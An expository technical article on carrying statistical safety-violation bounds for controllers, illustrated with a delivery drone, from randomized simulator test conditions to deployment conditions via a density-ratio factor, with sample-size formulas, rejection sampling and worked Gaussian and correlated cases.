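# Carrying a violation bound from randomized test conditions to deployment conditions

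## What a violation bound says and which distribution it refers to

A controller is the part of a machine, usually software, that turns sensor readings into commands, such as rotor speeds for a drone or brake pressure for a car. Whether it keeps the machine safe depends on quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the mass of the load, the friction of a surface or the strength of the wind. Engineers cannot check every combination of values because there are infinitely many. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) points out that the exact versions of these problems are often NP-hard, so computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Engineers commonly test the controller on randomly drawn combinations instead, and use statistics to bound the probability that it violates a safety requirement.

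Such a bound applies to the distribution from which the engineers drew the test conditions. Deployment conditions follow their own distribution, and extending the bound to them is a separate step with its own assumptions and tradeoffs.

### Conditions, distributions and violations

In the example of a delivery drone, ten quantities vary from flight to flight: the payload mass, how far the payload sits off centre, motor strength, battery voltage, air density, drag, sensor delay, wind speed, wind direction and gustiness. Their values for one flight make up an operating condition, written θ, and the number of varying quantities is m = 10. The engineers fix a range for each quantity and rescale it so that 0 is the lowest value and 1 is the highest. Every θ is then a point in a ten-dimensional box with sides of length 1.

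The engineers draw test conditions from a sampling distribution P, which they choose. Integrating its density p over any region of the box gives the probability of that region. For the drone, they sample each parameter uniformly and independently, so p equals 1 everywhere in the box and the probability of a region is its volume. The deployment distribution Q, with density q, describes the conditions the drone meets when it carries parcels at an actual site, and it has often not been measured.

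Suppose the safety requirement is that the drone stays at least two metres from any building for the whole flight. For a given controller, the violation set E contains the conditions under which the drone violates this requirement. Its probability is P(E) under sampling and Q(E) in deployment. The operator will accept at most one violating flight in a thousand, so the deployment target τ is 0.001. The operator wants to know whether Q(E) ≤ τ.

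These definitions assume that θ determines the outcome of a flight. If the outcome also depends on chance, such as sensor noise, an engineer can either include the noise in θ or define a violation in terms of a probability. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses a probability for a drone that must reach a target past obstacles in uncertain wind. Under each wind condition, the drone has some probability of completing the task, and the condition counts as a violation if that probability is below a stated level.

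### Why engineers sample broadly

Domain randomization means training or testing a controller in a simulator whose parameters change at random for each run. The engineer picks a range for each uncertain parameter. For each run, a program draws one value from every range, runs the simulator with those values, and records the outcome or, in training, adjusts the controller.

The ranges tend to be wide for two reasons. First, engineers may have no measurements from the deployment site at design time, and a wide range has a good chance of containing the conditions there. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) note in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* that knowledge of the true distribution can be very limited at this stage. Second, a manufacturer would like one test campaign to cover a windy coastal town, a hot inland city and future customers' sites.

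Test conditions sampled over a wide range still differ in distribution from deployment conditions. *L1-DRAC* (2025), a paper on adaptive control, lists moving a simulator-trained controller to a real system as one cause of distribution shift, in which a learned system receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it trained on. A drone at a single site encounters only part of the range the simulator covered. It may see light loads and mild winds nearly every day, which is a small part of that range.

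### Two levels of probability

A typical result reads: with confidence 1−β, the violation probability is at most ε. Two different things are random in that sentence.

A violation bound ε limits the probability that a new condition drawn from P falls in the violation set E. If P(E) ≤ ε = 0.001, this happens at most once in a thousand draws on average. *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) describes the violation probability as a long-run frequency. If the same decision is applied repeatedly to independent new draws, the share of violations approaches that probability.

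β concerns the test campaign itself. The N sampled conditions are random too, and an unlucky draw may represent the rest of the box badly. In the extreme case, which Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, use as an illustration, the draw could return the same condition N times. β caps the probability of being misled in this way. It is a property of the procedure and says nothing about how likely this particular drone is to crash: once the controller exists, its P(E) is a fixed number, which either lies below ε or does not.

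Alamo and colleagues call ε the accuracy, while Heinlein and colleagues call it the risk level. Because ε allows some failures, the guarantee covers most conditions but never all of them. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) raises this as a drawback for certain safety-critical uses.

### A bound for a controller that is already fixed

Suppose the design is finished. The engineers draw N conditions independently from P, and the drone violates the requirement in none of them. If P(E) were larger than ε, one run would miss the violation set with probability below 1−ε, and all N runs would miss it with probability below (1−ε)^N. Demanding that this last number be no larger than β, and solving for N, gives the sample size that suffices:

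N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1−ε))

Bai, Tempo and Fu state the bound in a slightly more general form in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*. After N draws, with confidence 1−β, the probability that a new condition gives a worse result than the worst one seen is at most ε. A clean test is the special case in which the worst result seen was acceptable.

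For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the numerator is 13.816 and the denominator is 0.0010005, so 13,809 clean runs are enough. The formula does not depend on the number of uncertain parameters or the controller's inner workings, so a neural network with a million weights needs as many runs as a controller with three gains.

Reducing ε requires far more additional runs than reducing β. Dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of runs by ten, while dividing β by ten adds only about 2,300, because β enters through its logarithm. Researchers in this field therefore readily choose values of β like 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁰. The formula also requires relatively few runs because it only bounds P(E) from above. To estimate P(E) to within ±0.001 at the same confidence, the classical Chernoff bound that Bai and colleagues quote requires ln(2/β)/(2ε²) runs, or roughly 7.25 million. *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, by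 Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, likewise reports explicit sample sizes much smaller than the classical ones.

The engineers may not discard a failed run, but they can decide before the test to tolerate up to r violations. A bound from Alamo and colleagues then gives a sufficient number of runs: (r + ln(1/β) + √(2r·ln(1/β)))/ε. With r = 1 and the drone's figures, that is about 20,100 runs.

Repairing the controller and rerunning it on the same conditions is a worse mistake, because the repaired controller depends on the sample and the argument above no longer applies. The repaired controller needs to be tested on newly drawn conditions. Even then, every new attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the sequential scheme of Alamo and colleagues tests each successive candidate on a new and slightly larger validation set to limit the total error.

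### A bound for a controller designed on the samples

The scenario approach lets a designer use the sampled conditions to choose the controller and still get a guarantee without a second test. It treats each of the N sampled conditions as a constraint and finds the design that minimizes the objective while satisfying all of them. A theorem then describes how that design performs on new samples.

Let k be the number of quantities that the designer is free to choose, such as feedback gains. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove that the resulting design has P(E) ≤ ε with confidence at least 1−β whenever

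Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k−1,

where C(N, i) counts the ways of picking i items out of N. The left side is a binomial tail: the probability of seeing fewer than k successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability ε.

The number k matters because a convex problem has at most k support constraints, however large N is. A sampled constraint is a support constraint if removing it changes the optimal design. Nearly all of the sample therefore acts as a check on a design that a few constraints determined. In one of Campi and Garatti's examples, the design is the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points on a plane. Three numbers fix the strip (slope, height and half-width), and only points on its edges can be support constraints. The theorem gives confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵ that the strip contains at least 99% of the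 probability.

The theorem requires independent draws from P. For each fixed θ, the set of designs that satisfy the requirement must be convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, but the requirement need not be convex in θ. The cost must also be convex, and the sampled problem must have a solution, with a fixed rule to break ties. When the number of support constraints always equals k, the formula is exact and cannot be improved. When k = 1, the sum reduces to (1−ε)^N, the same expression as for the fixed controller.

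Campi and Garatti's table gives 29,513 samples for ten design variables with ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁵. Tightening β to the 10⁻⁶ used for the drone raises this to about 32,700. Campi and colleagues also give a rule that needs no numerical solver, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + k), where k is the number of design variables. This rule is looser and gives about 47,600 samples for the same ε, β and k.

Garatti and Campi show that the formula does not give a valid claim about the case at hand if k is replaced by the number of support constraints counted after solving, for example four when k is ten. They construct a problem in which the violation probability is at least 1−q whenever the count is one, and q can be made arbitrarily small. A low count in that problem is rare and occurs exactly when the sample is misleading. The observed count can be used validly with a different formula and a confidence that refers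 to the whole procedure. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) describes the current form of this method, which replaces convexity with consistency conditions. For example, adding a scenario that the present decision already handles must leave the decision unchanged.

The convex theorem does not cover a neural-network controller trained by domain randomization, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect that the controller meets the consistency conditions either. It is simpler to learn a policy on one set of sampled environments and certify it on another, as Schnitzer and colleagues do. For the drone, one can train the controller by any method and then test it in 13,809 fresh simulated runs.

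### Valid for any P, and only for that P

Both results hold for any P, and the literature calls them distribution-free. This means that the engineers need not know P or assume that it has a particular shape, as long as they can draw samples from it. But the bound P(E) ≤ ε applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples, as Heinlein and colleagues state.

How much the difference between P and Q matters depends on where the samples came from. Schnitzer and colleagues imagine taking the drone outside on a new day and meeting new conditions. If those days are typical of later service, P and Q coincide and the bound already applies to deployment. If the samples come from a simulator with ranges that an engineer chose, P may not match Q. Campi and colleagues note that P sometimes measures how likely situations are and sometimes only the relative importance the designer gives them. In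 their worked example, they draw 5,206 plants uniformly from a square of parameter values and design a noise compensator that meets its performance level for all but 1% of the plants, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. That 1% is a share of the square's area, so it carries over to the plants in a factory only if they are spread evenly over the square.

Bai and colleagues write that the probability of the violation set is "meaningless" without some reasoning behind the choice of measure. They argue that, for the same controller and the same violation set, this probability can be made 0 by choosing a distribution that avoids the set, or 1 by choosing one that lies inside it.

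The drone example shows that this could plausibly happen. Suppose that at one site each of the ten parameters stays within a third of its tested range. The site's conditions then fill a sub-box with volume (1/3)^10, or one part in 59,049. If the controller fails everywhere in that sub-box and nowhere else, every flight at the site violates the requirement. Yet P(E) is about 0.000017, nearly sixty times below the bound of 0.001, so the claim P(E) ≤ 0.001 is true. A campaign of 13,809 runs would have about a 79% chance of placing no run in the sub-box, in which case it would find no violations.

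Neither theorem rules out such an extreme pattern of failures, although nobody expects it from a controller. To conclude anything about Q(E), the engineers need a further assumption that relates Q to P. The most direct one is that q is at most c times p everywhere, which gives Q(E) ≤ cP(E).

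## Deriving the bound and its cost in samples

Suppose that q(θ) ≤ c·p(θ) for every operating condition θ, and let E be the violation set of a given controller. Integrating both sides over E gives

Q(E) = ∫_E q(θ) dθ ≤ c · ∫_E p(θ) dθ = c·P(E).

If the tests have established that P(E) ≤ ε, the violation probability in deployment is at most cε. For the drone with ε = 0.001 and a site with c = 32, the bound is 0.032, or about one flight in 31.

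The number c is never below 1. Both densities integrate to 1, so integrating q ≤ cp over the whole box gives 1 ≤ c, with equality only when P and Q are the same distribution. Conversely, if Q(E) ≤ cP(E) for every set E, then it holds for the set where q exceeds cp, which is possible only if that set has probability zero. Bounding the density ratio is therefore equivalent to bounding the probabilities of all events. Heinlein and colleagues start from events. They define the relative variation distance M as the smallest number for which Q(E) ≤ M·P(E) holds for every E, and then show that M is the largest value of q/p. M equals 1 for identical distributions and changes when P and Q trade places, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

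The same step bounds the average of any quantity that is never negative. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, apply it to the squared error of a fitted function, whose average under Q is at most c times its average under P. The step also applies when sensor noise makes the outcome of a flight random even with θ fixed. If v(θ) is the probability of a violation under condition θ, the average of v in deployment is at most c times its average in testing.

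Both versions assume that a given θ leads to the same outcome, or to the same v(θ), in the tests and in deployment. The factor c corrects only for differences in how often each condition occurs, not for a simulator that computes the wrong flight path. The bound therefore does not cover crashes caused by an aerodynamic effect that the simulator leaves out.

### One test campaign for many sites

With probability at least 1−β over the N sampled conditions, P(E) ≤ ε. Whenever that inequality holds, Q(E) ≤ cε follows by arithmetic, so the bound on Q(E) also holds with probability at least 1−β.

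The result also holds simultaneously for every deployment distribution whose ratio is at most c. A manufacturer with fifty sites would normally have to divide β among fifty tests, because each test has its own chance of error. Here one test covers all fifty sites, and the bound can be wrong only if P(E) is above ε although the campaign was clean. Customers may choose their sites after seeing the test results, since the inequality holds for each fixed E and every admissible Q.

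β does not cover a mistake in c, however. An engineer who estimates c from a few hundred logged flights adds a second source of error, with its own probability, to the claim.

### Why no smaller factor works

Let P be uniform over the box and let Q be uniform over a part A of it. Then q equals 1/P(A) inside A and 0 outside, so c = 1/P(A). Suppose the violation set E lies inside A and P(E) = ε. Its probability in deployment is ε/P(A) = cε. Any factor smaller than c would give a false bound for this controller, so improving the inequality requires further assumptions.

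If A has a P-mass of ε or less, the violation set can cover all of A, as it did in the earlier sub-box example. A test result of P(E) ≤ ε therefore gives no information about any single region of P-mass ε or less. The formula gives the same result because c is then at least 1/ε, so cε is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous.

For ε = 0.001, the bound becomes vacuous at c = 1,000. The drone passes this point if each of its ten parameters stays within half of its tested range and conditions are uniform there, because c is then 2^10 = 1,024 and the bound is 1.024. In the sub-box example, c is 59,049 and the bound is about 59.

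Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, give a more general condition under which the factor is exact. They consider every distribution Q whose probabilities lie between γ times and c times those of a reference distribution P, where 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1. If P(E) ≤ (1−γ)/(c−γ), some Q in this family gives the set E a probability of exactly cP(E). With γ = 0 the condition becomes P(E) ≤ 1/c, so the factor is exact whenever the bound cP(E) is at most 1.

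A positive γ represents extra knowledge about the site. If γ = 0.5, the drone meets every kind of condition there at least half as often as in the tests. This knowledge does not lower the factor for small violation sets. With c = 32 and γ = 0.5, the factor stays exact for every E with P(E) up to about 0.016, so at ε = 0.001 the bound is still 0.032. The knowledge helps only when c is much larger. At c = 1,024, the conditions outside E keep at least half of their sampling probability, which caps Q(E) at about 0.50, whereas cε alone would be vacuous.

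These results concern the worst case. For a given site and controller, Q(E) may be far below cε, because it reaches cε only if the violations lie where q/p is largest. Claiming a smaller number requires a reason why the violations lie elsewhere.

### Which way round the ratio goes

The proof uses q/p, which is large for conditions that are common in deployment but rare in the tests. Test runs under conditions that are rare in deployment, where p/q is large, may be wasted, but they do not weaken the bound. For example, when Q is uniform on A, p/q is infinite everywhere outside A, and the bound still holds with c = 1/P(A).

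If the two distributions are exchanged, so that the engineers test only inside A and the drone then flies under conditions from the whole box, q/p is infinite outside A and no number of clean runs gives a bound on Q(E). For two normal distributions of wind speed with the same mean, the formula of Heinlein and colleagues reduces to the standard deviation in sampling divided by the one in deployment, provided that the first is larger. Sampling with twice the spread of the real wind therefore gives c = 2, while sampling with half the spread makes c infinite, because the frequency of very strong winds in the tests, relative to their frequency at the site, approaches zero as wind speed increases.

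Kalavasis and colleagues describe Q as "nature" and P as the "model" meant to approximate it. If q/p is bounded, an event that is very rare in the model is also rare in nature. They also prove that a bound on p/q can be enough if the error is a low-degree polynomial and Q has a suitable shape. That theorem relies on how polynomials behave outside the measured region, and an arbitrary violation set has no comparable property.

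### What the factor costs in runs

To meet a deployment target τ, the engineers need cε ≤ τ, so they must establish ε = τ/c in testing. Nemirovski and Shapiro introduced this rescaling for design problems. They showed that, within the range where the factor is exact, requiring a risk of at most τ under every distribution in their family is equivalent to requiring a risk of at most τ/c under the reference distribution.

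For a controller that is already fixed, replacing ε with τ/c in the formula for clean runs gives roughly (c/τ)·ln(1/β) runs, so the number of runs is nearly proportional to c. The table uses the drone's target τ = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, and its time column assumes each simulated run takes one second on one processor.

| c | Conditions at the site (uniform there) | ε needed | Clean runs needed | Computing time | Bound from only 13,809 clean runs |
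|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same as in the tests | 0.001 | about 13,800 | 3.8 hours | 0.001 |
| 32 | half the range in five of ten parameters | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 442,000 | 5.1 days | 0.032 |
| 1,024 | half the range in all ten | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | about 14 million | 164 days | 1.02 (vacuous) |
| 10¹⁰ | a tenth of the range in all ten | 10⁻¹³ | about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.4 million years | 10⁷ (vacuous) |

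A thousand processors would finish the third campaign in about four hours, so c = 1,024 is feasible with a fast simulator. The fourth would still take more than 4,000 years. Tests on real hardware become impractical at much smaller values of c. At ten minutes per flight, even the 442,000 runs for c = 32 would take more than eight years of continuous flying.

The engineers cannot stop early, even if the first runs show no violations. With fewer runs than the formula requires, a controller whose violation probability is slightly above τ/c would pass with probability greater than β.

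The method also requires a better controller, because the controller has to pass the longer campaign over the whole box. To have a 90% chance of no violation in 13,809 runs, it needs a P(E) of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less. For 442,000 runs, it needs about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ or less. Suppose the drone fails only in gales that never occur at the site, and that these gales make up one ten-thousandth of the box. Its violation probability at the site is zero, but the campaign for c = 32 would produce about 44 violations on average. A larger sample would not help, because P(E) is above the required 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. The operator would have to reject a controller that is safe at the site or pay to improve it in weather it will never meet.

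Designing a controller on the samples also takes about c times as many of them. Heinlein and colleagues insert the rescaled level into the scenario theorem, so τ/c replaces ε in its binomial sum. With k = 10 design variables and the drone's other figures, the number of samples grows from about 32,700 at c = 1 to about 1.05 million at c = 32 and 33.5 million at c = 1,024. All of these samples go into one optimization problem, which is much harder to spread over many machines than separate test runs of a finished controller.

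Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, regards this growth as one of two built-in limits of the scenario approach. The sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε, a rate that cannot be improved in general, and he judges the method prohibitively slow at ε = 10⁻⁵ or below. He adds that engineering needs such small values, while financial decisions do not. Faster computers have since lowered that threshold, but the rescaling brings ordinary targets close to it. For example, with τ = 0.001, a ratio of 100 requires ε = 10⁻⁵.

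The other limit Nemirovski names is that the scenario approach has no clear extension to a distribution known only to belong to some family. The rescaled theorem provides one for the family of all Q with q ≤ cp. It needs no new algorithm, because the designer solves the same problem with more samples. Heinlein and colleagues recommend this family for small risk levels because τ/c stays a fixed fraction of τ however small τ becomes, which is not true of the other measures of difference they compare.

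### Where the factor comes from: counting usable runs

Rejection sampling, a method for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another, explains why the factor is c. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace it to John von Neumann in 1951. Draw a condition θ from P and keep it with probability q(θ)/(c·p(θ)), which is never above 1 because q ≤ cp. The density of conditions that a program both draws and keeps is

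p(θ) · q(θ)/(c·p(θ)) = q(θ)/c.

This is proportional to q, so the kept conditions follow Q exactly. Its integral is 1/c, so the program keeps one draw in c on average. When Q is uniform on a part A of the box, the program keeps only the draws that land in A.

A campaign of N runs under P therefore contains, on average, N/c runs that count as tests under deployment conditions. At c = 32, the 442,000 runs contain about 13,800 usable ones, which is the number the engineers would have needed if they could have sampled from Q directly. They need the other 428,000 or so because they sampled from P instead. At c = 10¹⁰, a campaign of 13,809 runs has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing any usable runs.

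*Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) notes that the number of draws up to and including the first kept one follows a geometric distribution with mean c. The wait can be much longer than the mean. According to Block and Polyanskiy, c·ln(1/δ) draws are enough to get at least one usable draw with probability 1−δ. For c = 1,024 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 14,150 draws.

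That figure is close to the drone's 13,809 runs because the two calculations are exactly related. After N clean runs, the violation bound is the ε that solves (1−ε)^N = β. The chance that N runs contain no usable draw is (1−1/c)^N. Comparing the two expressions shows that the transferred bound, cε, is 1 or more exactly when this chance is β or more. The transferred bound is therefore vacuous exactly when the engineers cannot be confident, at their chosen level, that the campaign included even one run under deployment conditions. For 13,809 runs and c = 1,024, the chance of no usable draw is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above β = 10⁻⁶, and the transferred bound is 1.02.

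Block and Polyanskiy prove that rejection sampling is essentially the best possible rule for picking a draw from Q out of a sample from P, so a cleverer rule would not remove the factor. In the uniform case, this is because no rule can select a draw in A if none landed there. Block and Polyanskiy also remark that in many high-dimensional settings the ratio is finite but too large for the resulting guarantees to be meaningful.

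Rejection sampling requires more knowledge than the bound. Deciding which runs to keep requires computing q(θ)/p(θ) for each sampled condition, whereas Q(E) ≤ cε requires only the single number c. An operator who can compute q also has other options, such as drawing new test conditions from Q.

### An experiment with predictive control

Heinlein and colleagues tested the rescaled bound on a small control problem. The system was a double integrator, the standard textbook model of an object whose position and velocity the controller influences by setting its acceleration. A predictive controller plans its inputs for the next few time steps. The randomized version chooses this plan by the scenario approach, with sampled disturbances as the conditions. In the experiment, the plan covered two steps. Position and velocity each had to stay between −0.5 and 2, and the input between −1 and 1. Breaking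 any limit counted as a violation.

The disturbance has two components. For the design, the authors drew it uniformly from a square in which each component lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The actual disturbance was uniform over four squares in the corners, where both components have absolute values between 0.1 and 0.2. The authors chose this distribution as an estimate of the worst case. The corner squares make up a quarter of the full square's area, so c = 4.

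In each repetition, they drew 1,000 disturbances from the design distribution, computed a plan and applied it without replanning to 40,000 simulated trajectories with disturbances from the actual distribution. The share of trajectories that broke a limit estimates Q(E) for that plan. They repeated the procedure 800 times because the plan, and therefore its violation probability, depends on the random sample.

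In theory, the average violation probability under the design distribution is at most k/(N+1). The plan has two free inputs, so k = 2 and the bound is 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. With c = 4, the bound rises to about 0.8%. The violation probabilities measured under the actual distribution were slightly below the rescaled bound, both on average and across the whole histogram, and the predicted curve had the right shape. Without the change of distribution, the measurements matched the theory closely.

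The bound on the average comes from a formula that looks complicated until one reads it as a count of usable runs. Let i be the number of the N draws that rejection sampling would keep. Each draw has a 1/c chance, so i follows a binomial distribution; write b(i) for the probability of exactly i kept draws. The formula is

average of Q(E) ≤ Σ b(i) · k/(i+1), summed over i = k, …, N, plus Σ b(i), summed over i = 0, …, k−1.

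The term k/(i+1) is the ordinary prediction for a design based on i samples from the deployment distribution. If fewer than k draws are usable, the formula uses the worst case, a violation probability of 1. The paper describes the result as a weighted mean over smaller sample sizes. This is only an interpretation, since the actual plan satisfies all 1,000 sampled constraints, not just the usable ones. In the experiment, i is about 250 on average, and 2/251 is again about 0.8%. If c were 1,024, the same 1,000 draws would contain about one usable draw on average, and the formula would give 0.90.

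The close agreement at c = 4 is partly due to the choice of the corners. A plan that just satisfies 1,000 sampled constraints tends to fail under extreme disturbances, and the actual distribution contained only fairly extreme ones. If it had instead been uniform over the central square, where both components are at most 0.1 in size, c would still be 4 and the bound on the average would still be 0.8%, because that square is also a quarter of the full one. But the limits are linear in the disturbance, so each separates safe from unsafe disturbances along a straight line, and a line that reaches the central square cuts off at least an eighth of the full square. A plan with a violation probability of about 0.2% under the design distribution is unsafe on far less than an eighth of the full square, so none of these lines reaches the central square and the plan's violation probability under the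 central distribution would be exactly zero.

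## Computing the ratio for narrow, correlated and time-varying conditions

The drone's uniform tests have p = 1 everywhere in the box, so c, the largest value of q/p, is the peak of the deployment density q.

If the parameters vary independently of one another, both in the tests and in deployment, the ratio is a product of one-parameter ratios. Each factor reaches its maximum separately, so with c_j for the ratio of parameter j,

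c = c₁ · c₂ · … · c_m, and therefore ln c = ln c₁ + ln c₂ + … + ln c_m.

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove this sum rule as part of a wider theory. In their terms ln c is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, one member of a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. (Their letters run the other way: their P is the deployment distribution and their Q the sampling one.) The textbook *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) spells out what the product means for rejection sampling. If one parameter has ratio c₁, then d independent parameters of the same kind have ratio c₁^d, and the average number of draws per usable draw grows exponentially with d.

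### Uniform conditions over part of the range

Suppose that parameter j varies uniformly over a fraction w_j of its tested range. Its density there is 1/w_j, so

c = 1/(w₁ · w₂ · … · w_m).

This formula gives the earlier values of 32 for half the range in five parameters, 1,024 for half the range in all ten, and 10¹⁰ for a tenth of the range in all ten. The value of c does not depend on where the sub-box lies.

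With many parameters, c can be large even if each tested range is only slightly wider than the range at the site. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) illustrates this with a hypercube inside a slightly larger one. However thin the gap, the share of the larger cube's volume that lies inside the smaller one approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. If every tested range is 5% wider than the range at the site, c is 1.6 for ten parameters and about 130 for a hundred.

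The uniform distribution gives the smallest c. Any distribution Q that stays inside a region A satisfies 1 = Q(A) ≤ c·P(A), so c is at least 1/P(A), and only a Q with the same shape as P inside A reaches that value. Uneven conditions therefore raise c even if they cover the whole tested range, so an operator's report of seeing the full range does not show that c is small. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* uses the example of the density 6x(1−x) on the interval from 0 to 1, which peaks at 1.5 in the middle. Ten parameters with this density give c = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A triangular density over the full range peaks at 2 regardless of where the peak is, so ten triangular parameters give c = 1,024, the same as ten uniform parameters that each stay within half of their range.

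For a site that is uniform over a sub-box, measuring the difference between P and Q by the average of the ratio instead of its maximum does not avoid a large c. The ratio is the same everywhere in the sub-box, so its average under Q equals its maximum. Van Erven and Harremoës show more generally that when one distribution is the other restricted to a set A, every Rényi divergence has the same value, minus the logarithm of A's probability. This family includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio.

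### Gaussian conditions inside a uniform range

Measured quantities often cluster around a typical value. If a parameter follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ and the tests sample it uniformly from a range of width L, the peak of the Gaussian density is 1/(σ√(2π)) and the sampling density is 1/L. The ratio for that parameter is

c_j = L/(σ√(2π)) ≈ L/(2.51σ).

A Gaussian parameter therefore counts the same as a uniform one of width 2.51σ. An interval of that width around the mean holds only about 79% of the probability, so most people would guess a larger width from a histogram.

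With L = 10σ, the ratio is 3.99 for one parameter but 3.99¹⁰, or about 1.02 million, for ten such parameters. With L = 5σ, the ratio for ten is about 1,000. Halving the site's standard deviations multiplies c for ten parameters by 1,024. A more consistent site therefore gets a worse bound from the same tests, even though it is no more dangerous.

A Gaussian extends beyond any finite range, and the ratio is infinite outside that range. With L = 10σ and the mean at the center of the range, about 6 × 10⁻⁷ of the probability for each parameter lies outside it, which the slack term η can cover.

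### Gaussian conditions under Gaussian sampling

Engineers sometimes sample from a Gaussian too, for example when they start from a nominal value and a guess at its uncertainty. Let s be the standard deviation in sampling, σ the standard deviation in deployment, and d the distance between the two means. The logarithm of the ratio at a value x is

ln(s/σ) − (x − deployment mean)²/(2σ²) + (x − sampling mean)²/(2s²).

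Far from both means, the squared terms dominate, and the negative one outweighs the positive one only if s is larger than σ. The sampling spread must therefore be the wider one, as in the earlier wind-speed example. For unbounded ranges, *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* states the general principle that a finite ratio requires the sampling distribution to have the heavier tails.

For s > σ, setting the slope to zero locates the peak, and substituting it back gives the closed form that Heinlein and colleagues derive:

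c = (s/σ) · exp( d² / (2(s² − σ²)) ).

The ratio peaks beyond the deployment mean, on the side away from the sampling mean. For example, when s = 2σ and d = σ, the peak is σ/3 past the deployment mean. The table gives c for one parameter.

| Sampling spread | Same mean | Means σ apart | Means 2σ apart | Means 3σ apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = σ | 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| s = 1.1σ | 1.1 | 11.9 | about 15,000 | about 2 × 10⁹ |
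| s = 2σ | 2 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| s = 3σ | 3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

A sampling distribution that closely matches the expected spread gives a small c only if the mean is also right. With s = 1.1σ, an error of one standard deviation in the mean raises c from 1.1 to 11.9, while with s = 2σ it raises c from 2 to 2.4. Widening the distribution raises the value of c for matching means, which is s/σ, but makes c much less sensitive to an error in the mean. The effect of that error multiplies across parameters, so with ten parameters and s = 2σ, means that are σ apart in every parameter raise c from 1,024 to about 5,400.

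Kalavasis and colleagues warn that the ratio of two Gaussians with different means grows exponentially with the squared distance between the means. The formula gives the same growth for the maximum ratio when s exceeds σ. When the spreads are equal, any offset makes the maximum infinite, and the exponential growth instead describes averages of powers of the ratio, which stay finite.

With several Gaussian parameters, the variance in sampling must be at least the variance in deployment in every direction of the parameter space, including directions that mix parameters. Equivalently, the sampling covariance matrix Σ_P minus the deployment covariance matrix Σ_Q must have no negative eigenvalue. If the means also agree, Heinlein and colleagues' formula reduces to c = √(det Σ_P / det Σ_Q).

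### Correlated parameters

Domain randomization usually draws each parameter independently, but wind speed and gustiness tend to rise together at a real site. Suppose that both are Gaussian in deployment, with variance 1 and correlation 0.95, and that the tests sample them independently with the same means and a common variance s².

Along the diagonal where both parameters move together, the deployment variance is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. Across it, where one rises while the other falls, it is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Independent sampling has variance s² in both directions, so the ratio is finite only if s² is at least 1.95. The determinant of the deployment covariance is 1.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, which gives

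c = s²/√0.0975 ≈ 3.2 · s².

At the smallest allowed value, s² = 1.95, c is about 6.2, and increasing s² raises c. Matching each parameter's distribution exactly, with s² = 1, makes the ratio infinite. The tests then contain too few runs with both strong wind and strong gusts, and this shortage grows without limit as the combinations become more extreme.

The ratio does not depend on the units or scale used for each parameter, because a one-to-one change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor. Converting the two Gaussian parameters into uniform ones therefore leaves the ratio infinite. The ratio is finite if, instead, gustiness always stays within 0.05 of wind speed on the rescaled axes and conditions are uniformly distributed over this diagonal band. Each parameter still covers its full range, but the band fills only 9.75% of the square, so c is about 10.3.

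Moderate correlation is enough when many parameters share it. Let ten Gaussian parameters have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, as might happen if all of them partly follow the weather. The deployment variance is then 5.5 in the direction where all ten rise together and 0.5 in the nine directions perpendicular to it. Independent sampling needs a variance of at least 5.5 per parameter, and c is at least (5.5/0.5)^4.5, or about 48,600. For m parameters with a common positive correlation ρ, the smallest ratio under independent sampling with equal variances is

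c = [ (1 + (m−1)ρ) / (1 − ρ) ]^((m−1)/2).

Comparing the parameters one at a time misses the effect of their correlation. Van Erven and Harremoës prove a data-processing inequality: replacing θ by any summary of it, such as a single parameter, cannot increase the divergence between the two distributions. The ratio computed from each parameter's histogram is therefore at most the joint ratio, and when the parameters are correlated, even the product of these ratios can be too small. In the example with s² = 1.95, each parameter has a ratio of 1.4, and the product of the two ratios is 1.95, less than a third of the joint ratio of 6.2.

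### Disturbances redrawn during a run

Some quantities change within a run. A simulator may draw a new gust at every time step, in which case the operating condition θ includes the whole sequence of gusts. If the gusts are independent across steps in both the tests and deployment, and one step has ratio c_step, a run of T steps has

c = (c_step)^T.

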